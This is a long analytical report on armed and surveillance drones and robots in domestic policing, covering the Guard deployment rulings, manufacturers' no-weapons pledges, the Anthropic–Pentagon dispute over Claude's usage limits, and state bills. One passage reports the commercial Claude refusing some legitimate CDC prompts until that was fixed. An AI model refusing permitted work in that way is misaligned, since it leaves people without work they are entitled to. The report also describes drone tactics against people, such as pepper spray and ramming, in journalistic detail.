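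The same gap would matter if CBP wanted to arm its drones. In 2013 EFF published a 2010 planning document in which the agency raised the possibility of fitting Predators with "non-lethal weapons" to immobilize people. CBP said it had no plans to do so. CBP might need the FAA's permission under Section 363 to arm a drone, but it would not need the Defense Secretary's.

In July 2025, Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, responded to the Los Angeles flights with the Ban Military Drones Spying on Civilians Act. It would bar every federal executive agency from spending money to operate certain drones to surveil Americans "engaged in protests or civil disobedience". According to DefenseScoop, the bill covers all versions of the MQ-9, any drone that can reach 10,000 feet, long-endurance drones that fly at medium or high altitude, and drones with an airframe first developed for the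 U.S. armed forces. The President would also have to report to Congress each year on flights for novel or unauthorized purposes, including any weapons the drones carried.

Because the bill applies to civilian agencies, it would close the gap that CBP used. But it would not cover crewed planes like the RC-26B or many small police-style drones. CBP could also argue again that it was protecting officers, not watching protesters, and a court would have to decide the purpose of a flight whose camera did both. The bill would not prohibit an agency from using force from a drone.

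The House referred it to the Armed Services and Judiciary committees. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### Troops in Los Angeles

President Trump sent troops to the same protests that the Predators flew over. On June 7, 2025, he used 10 U.S.C. 12406 to take control of 4,000 members of the California National Guard. According to the Governor of California (2025), this was about a third of the Guard's active members, and no President had used the section over a governor's objection before. Trump also sent 700 Marines. California sued, and courts issued rulings in the case, *Newsom v. Trump*, over the next sixteen months. During that time, the Supreme Court ruled on a similar deployment in Illinois.

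| Date | Court | Ruling | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | District court, San Francisco | Trump took over the California Guard illegally | An appeals court suspended the order a week later |
| September 2, 2025 | District court, San Francisco | Troops in Los Angeles violated the Posse Comitatus Act | On hold pending appeal as of December 2025 |
| December 10, 2025 | District court, San Francisco | Trump must give the Guard back | The Guard returned to state control at the end of the month |
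| December 23, 2025 | Supreme Court | Trump likely lacked authority to call up the Guard in Illinois | Trump announced a withdrawal from three cities |
| October 23, 2026 | Ninth Circuit appeals court | The California takeover was likely illegal | Little immediate effect, because the deployment was over |

JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* (2025) explains that the California case raised two separate questions. The first was whether Trump could take control of the Guard at all. The second was whether the troops, once under federal command, could make arrests, patrol streets and control crowds.

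Judge Charles Breyer of the district court ruled first on the takeover. He found that Trump had not met the conditions in Section 12406 and had violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended that order in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025). The three judges rejected the administration's claim that courts could not review the President's decision, but they asked only whether it was a "colorable", or plausible, assessment of the facts and law "within a range of honest judgment". Violence that obstructed federal officers met that test, even if the officers could still do most of their work. The court used the same test again in *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025), a case about Portland.

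California's claim under the Posse Comitatus Act took longer because it depended on what the soldiers were doing. In June, Breyer found that the state had not shown a likely violation, as his later ruling recounts (Breyer, 2025). The appeals judges did not take up the matter, saying that disputes over how the troops were being used were "not before us" (Courthouse News). After a three-day trial in August, Breyer decided that the troops had broken the law by setting up perimeters and traffic blockades and helping control crowds. The administration argued that the President has constitutional power to protect federal property and officers, and that such protection is exempt from the Act. Breyer rejected this because the claimed power is not an express exception.

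The trial also showed how a large deployment produces witnesses. Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the troops, testified that he had objected to a plan to use them in an immigration operation at MacArthur Park in Los Angeles, and that a Border Patrol chief had questioned his loyalty to the country. A revised operation still went ahead in July, but his testimony helped the judge learn what had happened.

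Only about 100 California National Guard members were still in the Los Angeles area when Breyer ordered Trump in December to return the Guard to state control, according to OPB's *Judge orders Trump to end California National Guard troop deployment* (2025). SFist (2025) reported their return to state control on December 31, more than six months after Breyer first ordered it.

### "Regular forces" in the Supreme Court

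In October 2025 Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard to protect federal officers and buildings around Chicago, and also sent federalized Guard members from Texas. He relied on the clause of Section 12406 that applies when the President is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. Nearly everyone in the litigation assumed that "regular forces" meant federal police officers, such as ICE agents, so they argued about whether those officers could cope with the protests.

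April Perry, the district judge in Illinois, had studied the statute's history and concluded that the phrase meant the full-time military. Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* explains that Congress had reason to put the Army first when it wrote the law in 1908, because many people thought the state militias were undisciplined and likely to cause bloodshed. Law professor Marty Lederman sent the Supreme Court a brief supporting Perry's reading, and the justices asked both sides to address it.

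In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the Supreme Court adopted that reading, which hurt the administration's case. If "regular forces" means the military, a President may use the clause only when the military cannot do the job. The Court thought this made sense only where the military could lawfully do the job. Under the Posse Comitatus Act it usually cannot, unless another law expressly allows it, and Trump had not invoked such a law.

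Trump's lawyers instead relied on the President's claimed constitutional power to protect federal people and property. They argued that the Posse Comitatus Act did not restrict this power because protection is not "executing the laws". The Court replied that, if so, it was hard to see how protection could count as executing the laws under Section 12406, which the administration had used to call up the Guard.

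Five justices joined this reasoning. Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the result on the narrower ground that Trump had never determined that the military was unable to do the job. Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch dissented. Alito objected that the Court had decided the case on an argument that Illinois had given up in the lower courts. In this preliminary order, the Court decided only what the law "likely" means, but Kavanaugh expected lower courts to treat the order as precedent.

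Kavanaugh also worried about a hypothetical case in which a mob was about to storm the federal courthouse in Philadelphia, the police were outnumbered, and no soldiers were close enough to help. Under the Court's reading, the President presumably could not use this clause to call up the Guard. Kavanaugh thought the ruling might lead Presidents to use full-time soldiers more often, since the Court had not ruled on the claimed power to send them to protect federal property.

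That would be a strange result, because the administration had argued in its brief to the justices that full-time soldiers were badly suited to policing American streets and might provoke more resistance, whereas Guard members had "greater local knowledge, ties to the community, and domestic focus". Just Security calls this a "stunning concession" that would make it hard to justify sending soldiers later. If troops from outside a community are more likely to make a confrontation worse, people operating armed machines from outside the city seem an even poorer choice.

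After the ruling, Trump announced that the federalized Guard would leave Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, but promised to "come back, perhaps in a much different and stronger form".

### The 2026 ruling and the Insurrection Act

The California appeal continued after the troops had gone home. The Justice Department asked to drop it, but the Ninth Circuit refused, according to Moore (2026), in *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat*. The department presumably wanted to avoid an unfavorable precedent. On October 23, 2026, a divided panel upheld the injunction against the deployment and found a violation of the separation of powers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*.

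The administration had also claimed that there was a rebellion in Los Angeles, which is another ground for a call-up under Section 12406. The court held that this was not even a plausible assessment within the range of honest judgment, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), a press release from the governor's office. The test that had favored Trump in June 2025 could therefore also constrain him. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, welcomed the narrow definition of rebellion and the limited deference to the President, but acknowledged that the ruling came too late to affect the deployment.

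None of these decisions interpreted the Insurrection Act. Trump had not invoked it in Illinois, and Kavanaugh noted that the Court's opinion did not address it. A President who invoked it would not have to satisfy Section 12406.

Judges might still insist on checking whether the Insurrection Act's conditions are met. Braver (2026) argued in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History* that any court deciding how far to trust the President's judgment must look at how Congress has changed the law over time. EconoTimes' *Scholar Says Insurrection Act History Narrows Presidential Deference* (2026) summarizes Braver's view as being that only one of the Act's four grounds for deployment calls for broad deference. Just Security adds that Sections 252 and 253 are about enforcing the law, so an administration that still maintained that guarding federal buildings is not law enforcement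 might have trouble using those sections to protect those buildings. It could change its position, but it would then lose its argument for sending soldiers without the Insurrection Act.

Justice Gorsuch's Illinois dissent raised the more basic question of when, if ever, the Constitution allows the federal government to use professional soldiers for domestic law enforcement. The Court has avoided answering that question for more than two centuries.

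### Lawsuits against a small remote force

The states' clearest wins concerned the President's power to take over their National Guards. Those rulings protect governors, as well as residents, from one kind of military policing. The judges did not have to consider what weapons the troops carried, whether a person controlled each use of force, or how few people could do the work.

Suppose a President kept the troops out of Los Angeles and instead had 20 operators at a base in another state fly drones carrying pepper spray over the protests. If the operators were California Guard members called up by the President, the state could bring the same suit, because the limits on Section 12406 apply to a call-up of any size. But a President, who needs a call-up to get thousands of extra people, could find 20 operators without one.

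If the operators were full-time soldiers, California could not complain about losing its Guard. It could still sue under the Posse Comitatus Act, and Breyer's reasoning about crowd control should cover a drone that drives people off a street with pepper spray. The administration would probably answer that the drones were protecting a federal building, a defense the Supreme Court has not ruled on.

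If the operators worked for CBP, protesters could make neither argument and would have to rely on the Constitution's protections for speech and against unreasonable force. They could ask a judge to forbid particular tactics, but suing the operator for damages would be difficult. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let an innkeeper sue a Border Patrol agent personally for excessive force. An injured protester might be able to sue the federal government instead, under a statute that allows some claims for wrongs by its employees.

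Drones would make proof harder to get in some ways and easier in others. Thousands of people saw the troops in Los Angeles, and their commander testified in court. Twenty drone operators in a closed room would provide far fewer witnesses, and residents might not know which agency was flying the drones. But drones can record everything their cameras see, which could give a judge better evidence than a frightened soldier's memory, though only if the agency keeps the video and hands it over. The Air Force investigators found that recording varied from place to place in 2020, and that Guard crews and analysts promptly deleted images they did not need. The deletions were meant to protect privacy, but they could also remove evidence of misconduct.

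Lawsuits take time, which is a bigger problem when they concern drones. The Los Angeles deployment lasted for months, long enough for a trial, and Breyer's first order came within days. A drone operation could be over in an evening, before a lawyer had found out who was responsible. The Ninth Circuit's refusal to drop the California appeal shows that judges may still rule after an operation ends if the case is already before them. Military lawyers deciding whether to approve another call-up will have to take that ruling into account, but little in it applies to CBP's drones.

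## Manufacturers' promises not to arm their products, 2022 to 2026

A government that polices with machines needs fewer people to carry out its orders, but it still needs suppliers, who can refuse much as soldiers can refuse orders. Few states forbid police to put a less-lethal weapon on a drone, so a supplier's refusal may be a bigger obstacle than any statute.

### Axon's Taser drone

Axon, which makes the Taser and sells cameras to police departments, announced on June 2, 2022, that it would develop a drone armed with a Taser. Nine days earlier, a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, wrote on Twitter that it was time to "make this technology a reality" and to discuss how to introduce "non-lethal drones into schools" ethically (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school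 shootings*).

Axon would have installed the drones in buildings in advance. After cameras and sensors detected a shooter, a first responder would fly a drone to the scene, with the aim of "incapacitating an active shooter in less than 60 seconds", according to *Plans for Taser-equipped drone halted as 9 on ethics board resign* (Mannie, 2022). *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone* reports that the drone would fire electroshock darts and that Axon also considered using it in businesses and other public places. Since a person would have operated the drone by remote control, the plan would probably have satisfied a rule requiring a human in the loop.

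More than a year earlier, Axon had proposed a Taser drone for police departments to its outside ethics board of 13 members. The drone could disarm someone from a distance and spare an officer from having to shoot. The board feared that police would misuse the drone, use force more often and harm communities they already policed too heavily. It voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*.

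The school plan went further than the one the board had rejected. Vice quotes the board's objection to drones in schools "operated by someone other than police". EFF warned of mission creep and cited a *USA Today* study that linked more than 500 deaths since 2010 to police Tasers. One of EFF's lawyers sat on the board in a personal capacity.

Nine board members resigned, and Axon halted the project on June 6 (Balsamo, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, 2022). The company now said it had meant its announcement to "initiate a conversation" (Government Fleet, *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone*, 2022). Some news reports called the halt a cancellation, but Axon called it a pause, which it can end at any time.

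The board's vote was only advisory and did not stop Axon. The resignations did, but they depended on publicity, and the members who resigned could not use that pressure again. By September 2023 Axon had bought a maker of military drones and had apparently removed the old board's reports from its website, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). The board's former web address led to Smith's letter about the pause. It was unclear whether Axon was still consulting any ethics experts about the drone.

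### The robot makers' open letter

In October 2022 six companies published an open letter against arming robots. The six were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics, the Chinese company Unitree, and Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot. The companies were responding to online videos of people fitting weapons to robots that anyone could buy. One of those robots was a Spot, according to *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* (Contreras, 2022).

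The companies promised not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and said "we will not support others to do so", as quoted in Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022). They also said they would try to keep customers from arming the robots. They asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse and invited everyone else in robotics to make the same pledge, according to Robotics and Automation News (2022).

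The letter binds only the companies that signed it and has no penalties or outside inspector. It also covers only general-purpose robots, so a signatory could arguably design a new machine as a weapon without breaking its promise.

The promise has no exception for government customers, so a signatory that fitted a gun to a robot for a police department would break it. But the companies also said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws (summarized in Liarokapis, 2022, *Not Weaponizing Robots*). Those technologies seem to include the bomb-disposal robot that Dallas police turned into a weapon. Boston Dynamics still supports police use of unarmed robots, for example to inspect suspicious packages or search for missing people.

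Several companies with a stake in the issue did not sign, including Ghost Robotics, Remotec, Axon and the drone maker Skydio. Ghost Robotics, an American rival of Boston Dynamics, had shown one of its robot dogs with a rifle at an Army trade show a year earlier. Remotec made the San Francisco police robot that was the same type as the one used in Dallas.

Unitree's record is the most doubtful of the six. In May 2024, during an exercise in Cambodia, Chinese soldiers displayed a robot dog that had a rifle on its back and looked like a Unitree model. Unitree has denied selling robots to the Chinese military. If that is true, the company kept its promise and the army got the robot another way, perhaps through a reseller. A video from late 2022 showed a drone dropping off a robot dog that carried a machine gun. Michigan Tech attributed that robot to an unnamed Chinese company, so the video is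 not evidence against Unitree.

Open Robotics could refuse to help arms makers, but it could not stop them from using its best-known product, the Robot Operating System. Anyone may download the software for free, and its license does not forbid military use. The letter also does not require a company's new owner to keep its pledge. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Open Robotics' commercial arm in December 2022, and Rockwell Automation bought Clearpath in 2023.

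### Skydio's change of mind

Skydio, the leading American maker of autonomous drones, supplies entire fleets to police departments. In 2020 its chief executive, Adam Bry, discussed the company's ethics in an interview with the technology news site The Verge. According to Hollister's *Skydio says it's not pivoting away from consumer drones*, the headline was that Skydio "won't weaponize its self-flying tech".

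Bry, Skydio's CEO, walked back the company's no-weapons promise on The Verge's podcast on June 15, 2026, when the host asked about weapons on military drones. "This is an area where I've gotten some things wrong," he said. He said earlier statements had led people to believe that "we would prevent the military from putting weapons on our drones". He now thought it "misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban a use because it seemed evil to them. DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) quotes him as saying that weaponization was "not our place to decide" and notes that the old commitment was still online.

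A promise not to weaponize drones can mean that a company will not build armed drones, or that it will not let customers arm the drones they buy. Bry dropped the second promise for military customers. He did not announce an armed Skydio drone, and none of his quoted remarks concerned weapons on police drones.

EFF acknowledged that the question had been about the military but concluded that Skydio would not restrict what any customer did with its drones. This inference is reasonable, because Bry's argument against second-guessing customers also applies to police. Skydio could still treat the two differently, on the ground that soldiers need weapons for war and police rarely need armed drones. EFF was also alarmed that another company planned to test irritant-shooting drones in schools in Georgia and Florida that fall.

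EFF argued that whether American police armed their drones now depended more on companies' ethics than on laws. That is true in much of the country, but not in the few states that ban armed police drones.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is much better documented because it went to court. Anthropic makes Claude, an AI model that can write, analyze information and carry out tasks with software. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms allowed many uses that Anthropic's ordinary terms did not, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions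 for Summary Judgment* (2026).

These limits were narrow. The limit on warfare did not rule out weapons with a human in the loop, and its wording would not obviously cover a police drone that released pepper spray by itself. The limit on surveillance mattered more for people inside the United States, because a government has to find its critics before it can use force against them.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not considered when they wrote existing law.

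Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on January 9, 2026, that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On February 24 he gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and force Anthropic to provide it without the limits. He would do so under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs.

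Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the President and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces.

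This argument is serious because voters can remove a President but not the head of Anthropic, and a commander should not need a company's permission in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits.

But "any lawful use" leaves the decision to elected legislators only if they have passed a law on the subject, and Congress had not required a human decision before an autonomous weapon fires. In practice, the clause left the decision largely to the Pentagon, under a directive that the department can rewrite. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the dispute did prompt several bills in Congress.

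The two sides agreed on more than their public statements suggested. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". He objected to a company selling the military something essential while keeping control over lawful uses of it. The two sides disagreed over whether a supplier may attach conditions to a sale, and whether the government may do more than take its business elsewhere if the supplier insists on them.

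### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged each action in a separate court. In April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The court did not want judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws define the risk differently.

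| | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date (2026) | August 27 | September 25 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
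| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote three days after Hegseth announced the decision. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin did not think officials who feared sabotage would behave that way. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

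The D.C. Circuit majority did not require any sign of bad intentions, writing that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was targeting deceptive acts such as sabotage, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

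Henderson's reading seems more natural for a law about sabotage and malicious functions, since a buyer who signs a contract containing a limit knows about it. But the majority's reading is binding for now, and the second designation remains in force. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

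### Enforcing a promise

A contract is stronger than a public pledge because the manufacturer can sue a buyer who breaks it, or stop serving that buyer. But the people protected by a limit on weapons are seldom parties to the contract. If police armed a drone in breach of the manufacturer's terms and injured a protester, the protester usually could not sue under those terms. The manufacturer could, but it might not want to sue a large customer.

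The supplier also has to find out about the breach. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Lin called its limits "purely contractual" because the company had no technical means of enforcing them. A company in that position can only ask questions, and the Pentagon held those against Anthropic. Michael's memorandum complained that the company's leaders had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

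A supplier can put more pressure on a customer by withholding updates, repairs or spare parts, but this works slowly. Lin found that Anthropic could not change or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon had it, so the company could not have interfered with an operation already under way. Over several years, though, a military that received no new versions would fall behind. The D.C. Circuit relied on this need for new versions when it wrote that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

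Technical locks are the most direct method, and they suit software better than machines. Developers can train an AI model to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Such refusals can work without anyone watching, but they can also block legitimate work. A drone maker has fewer options. It can keep its own software from aiming or firing a weapon, but a drone that can lift a camera can usually lift something else, such as the magnet that deputies in Sacramento attached with tape.

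The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes strong locks legally riskier for companies that sell to the federal government. Lin ruled for Anthropic partly because the company could not interfere with Claude after delivery. Under the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law, a company that can make its product refuse an order may be a supply-chain risk because of that ability, even if its motives are good. A supplier that wants to keep its promise therefore has to rely on a limit it cannot enforce or risk losing the government as a customer. The ruling does not give city police departments the same power over their suppliers.

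Competition weakens promises even without government pressure. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. By June the military was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). In September the Pentagon's technology chief said that 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic (Constantin, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026). The department expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Anthropic's refusal caused the Pentagon months of work and some embarrassment, but it did not leave the military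 without AI.

Suppliers are a weaker check than soldiers in that one willing company may be able to equip the whole force, while a President who needs 4,000 troops needs thousands of willing soldiers. Refusal by suppliers would work only if every capable company joined in, or if employees made it hard for the others to take over the work. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but they did so as individuals, and their companies remained candidates for the work.

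Even a sincere promise can fail when a robot is resold, because the second owner never signed the manufacturer's terms and the manufacturer may not know who that owner is. Boston Dynamics did not claim that the 2022 pledge could solve this. Its chief executive at the time, Robert Playter, told Axios in a statement reprinted by The Robot Report that the company was concerned about "makeshift efforts by individuals" to arm robots they had bought. He wanted a "policy that prohibits bad actors from misusing" the technology. Only governments can enforce such a policy against people who never dealt with the company.

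## State disputes over armed police and school drones, 2023 to 2026

State legislators who wanted to turn the robot makers' pledge into law had to decide whether the law should apply to police. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0101*, which took effect on June 16, 2023, applies only to police. It forbids a police agency to equip a drone with any firearm, laser weapon, "kinetic impact projectile" (such as a rubber bullet), chemical irritant, or "any other lethal or non-lethal weapon".

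Legislators elsewhere who want a broad ban can use the Illinois weapons clause as a model, because it leaves police little room to argue that a particular weapon or emergency is exempt. The clause names less-lethal weapons, which North Dakota's legislature dropped from its own ban in 2015. The neighboring section of the Illinois act, on facial recognition, has exceptions for terrorist threats and for swift action to prevent imminent harm to life. The weapons section has no exceptions, so a department could not easily claim that legislators meant to allow an armed drone in a hostage crisis.

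In return, the same act let police fly camera drones on some emergency calls and at parades, concerts and food festivals, but not at political protests. The ACLU of Illinois, which had long opposed unrestricted police drones, stayed neutral, according to DroneXL (2023).

The state's attorney general can investigate police departments and ask a court to stop a violation. If the court finds a pattern of violations, the department loses the use of its drones for at least six months. For a department that flies drones every day, that should be a stronger deterrent than Virginia's rule, which only keeps evidence out of court. A single shooting might not amount to a pattern, but the department would have to remove the pilot from its drone program if the violation was "willful and wanton".

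The Illinois ban covers a wide range of weapons but applies only to aircraft, so police may still arm a ground robot. It does not apply to private owners. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5275* (2026), a February bill, would forbid private individuals and companies from putting the same weapons on drones.

### California's vetoed ban

In 2024 Akilah Weber, a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, proposed a ban on armed ground robots and drones that applied to both police and civilians. Her bill, AB 2681, would have made it illegal to manufacture, modify, sell, transfer or operate a robotic device carrying a weapon. It defined a "robotic device" as any machine that moves and works at a distance from its operator, whether it follows commands or responds to its own sensors. Its examples of weapons included firearms, stun guns and chemical irritants. CalMatters' *AB 2681* reproduces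 the bill's successive versions.

The bill exempted the Defense Department and its contractors, academic research, film props and robot competitions, but it had no general exception for police. Government officials could use an armed robot only to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone's life was in imminent danger. Police trying to reach a gunman could therefore have used a robot to blow open a door, but not to fire tear gas at him. The property exception might have allowed the potentially lethal breaching charge that San Francisco's police wanted in 2022.

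AB 2681 required a human operator only in its exception for robot competitions. That exception covered only "nonautonomous" machines, so a hobbyist could not enter an armed robot that fought by itself.

Legislators weakened the bill as they revised it, cutting the fine from between $5,000 and $25,000 to between $100 and $2,000. Police lobbied for an exemption, and one late version exempted every "governmental entity", but legislators removed those words in the next version. Weber had rejected the police exemption, according to Government Technology's *ACLU Urges California Governor to Sign Killer Drone Ban*. Both chambers passed the bill with no votes against it.

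The ACLU's California lobbying arm urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. In its letter, the group argued that "it is too easy to pull a trigger from behind an office desk" and that police who could kill without risk would kill more often. It also warned that armed robots patrolling a protest would discourage people from speaking out.

The California Police Chiefs Association opposed the bill. It said that if a gunman had already committed violence and barricaded himself, officers would have to risk gunfire to deliver a less-lethal device, such as a flash-bang grenade, that a machine could have delivered. The ACLU replied that the bill banned only weapons "specifically designed" to threaten people or to kill, incapacitate or gravely injure them. This does not resolve the chiefs' objection, because police use flash-bangs to incapacitate people and the bill listed chemical irritants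 by name.

Newsom sided with the chiefs and vetoed the bill on September 22. In *AB 2681 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) supported the aim of restricting armed robots but objected that the bill would "prohibit beneficial law enforcement use of such devices". For example, he wrote, police sometimes use remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force against armed, barricaded suspects and drive them into the open.

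Newsom's less-lethal example is a good reason for an exception, since tear gas from a robot may end a standoff without anyone shooting. But it is a weak reason to leave police robots with guns unregulated, and Newsom did not defend those. He could only sign or veto the whole bill, so the limits on lethal robots and on private owners failed along with the part he disliked. ACLU California Action (2024) responded that "killer police robots on domestic soil" were a step too far, but did not address his example.

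Weber said last-minute opposition had "blindsided" her and promised to try again, according to DroneXL (2024). By January 2025 she was a state senator, under the name Akilah Weber Pierson, and her new bill gave the police what they had asked for. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 93* (2025) exempted any employee or agent of a federal, state or local agency acting within the scope of their job. Under another clause, the bill did not "prohibit, or regulate" the purchase or operation of robots by any government body.

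The new bill lost the ACLU's support. It passed the Senate Public Safety Committee 6 to 0 on April 1, 2025, but the ACLU and other critics attacked its police exemption at the hearing, according to the Daily Journal's *'Killer robots' bill debate turns tense over exception for police* (2025). A later committee held the bill on May 23, and it died in February 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 93*. California was left without a ban for either police or civilians, although no legislator had voted against banning both.

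A bill with a narrower exception might have satisfied Newsom. It could have banned all armed police robots except remotely operated ones used to deliver less-lethal force to an armed person behind a barricade. Neither of Weber's bills took that form.

### School drones in Florida and Georgia

In 2022, Axon halted its plan for a Taser drone in schools, but a Texas company, Campus Guardian Angel, has since put a similar idea into practice. Florida was the first state to deploy the company's drones, according to *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (Prieur, 2025).

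The company keeps 30 to 60 drones in the ceilings of each school. When a school official presses a panic button, company staff in Austin, Texas, open a three-dimensional map of the building and control the drones over the internet. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that a company commander plans the operation and decides whether to engage, while FAA-certified pilots fly the drones. Local police can watch the video and talk to the commander.

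The company's chief executive, Justin Marston, told Prieur that the operators increase force in steps. First they sound a siren and order the gunman to drop the gun and lie down. If he does not, they cover him in pepper spray. If he still does not stop, a pilot can fly a drone into him at 50 or 60 miles per hour, which Marston compared to being hit by a baseball bat. The company aims to launch within five seconds, reach the gunman within 15 and weaken or incapacitate him within 60. Marston said most school shootings end within two minutes.

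The system keeps a human in the loop and has two advantages over a police officer with a gun. Its operators begin with a warning, as the United Nations' Basic Principles require when there is time, and they can try pepper spray on an armed person without risking their own lives.

The danger is that the pilot must decide quickly. Unlike the deputies in Sacramento, who could take their time, a pilot in Austin may have less than a minute to find a gunman among fleeing students and distinguish him from a plainclothes officer or a teacher who has just taken the gun away. The last step, a blow like one from a baseball bat, can also kill if it hits the head, so it may not be less-lethal.

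Florida's legislators put $557,000 for the program in the 2025–26 state budget and $564,500 in the next. At the company's list price of $15,000 for a box of six drones, equipping one school costs $75,000 to $150,000. The first grant could therefore have equipped three to seven schools. Prieur listed the districts in November 2025 as Broward, Leon and Volusia. By July 2026, News4JAX's *Florida approves $564K for school‑safety drone program; state spending tops $1M* (2026) named Brevard instead of Broward. The education department had not said whether the new money would go to more districts.

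Paying for drones in a budget does not by itself give a company's employees police powers. A pilot who struck a gunman with a drone would presumably rely on the ordinary right to defend other people against a deadly attack. That right would cover a real school shooting but might not cover striking a student who had a knife but was threatening nobody. Section 363, the federal ban on drones with dangerous weapons, probably does not apply to pepper spray. A collision at 60 miles per hour is more dangerous, but the section forbids drones "equipped or armed with" a dangerous weapon, and the company could argue that this wording covers only weapons a drone carries, not the drone itself.

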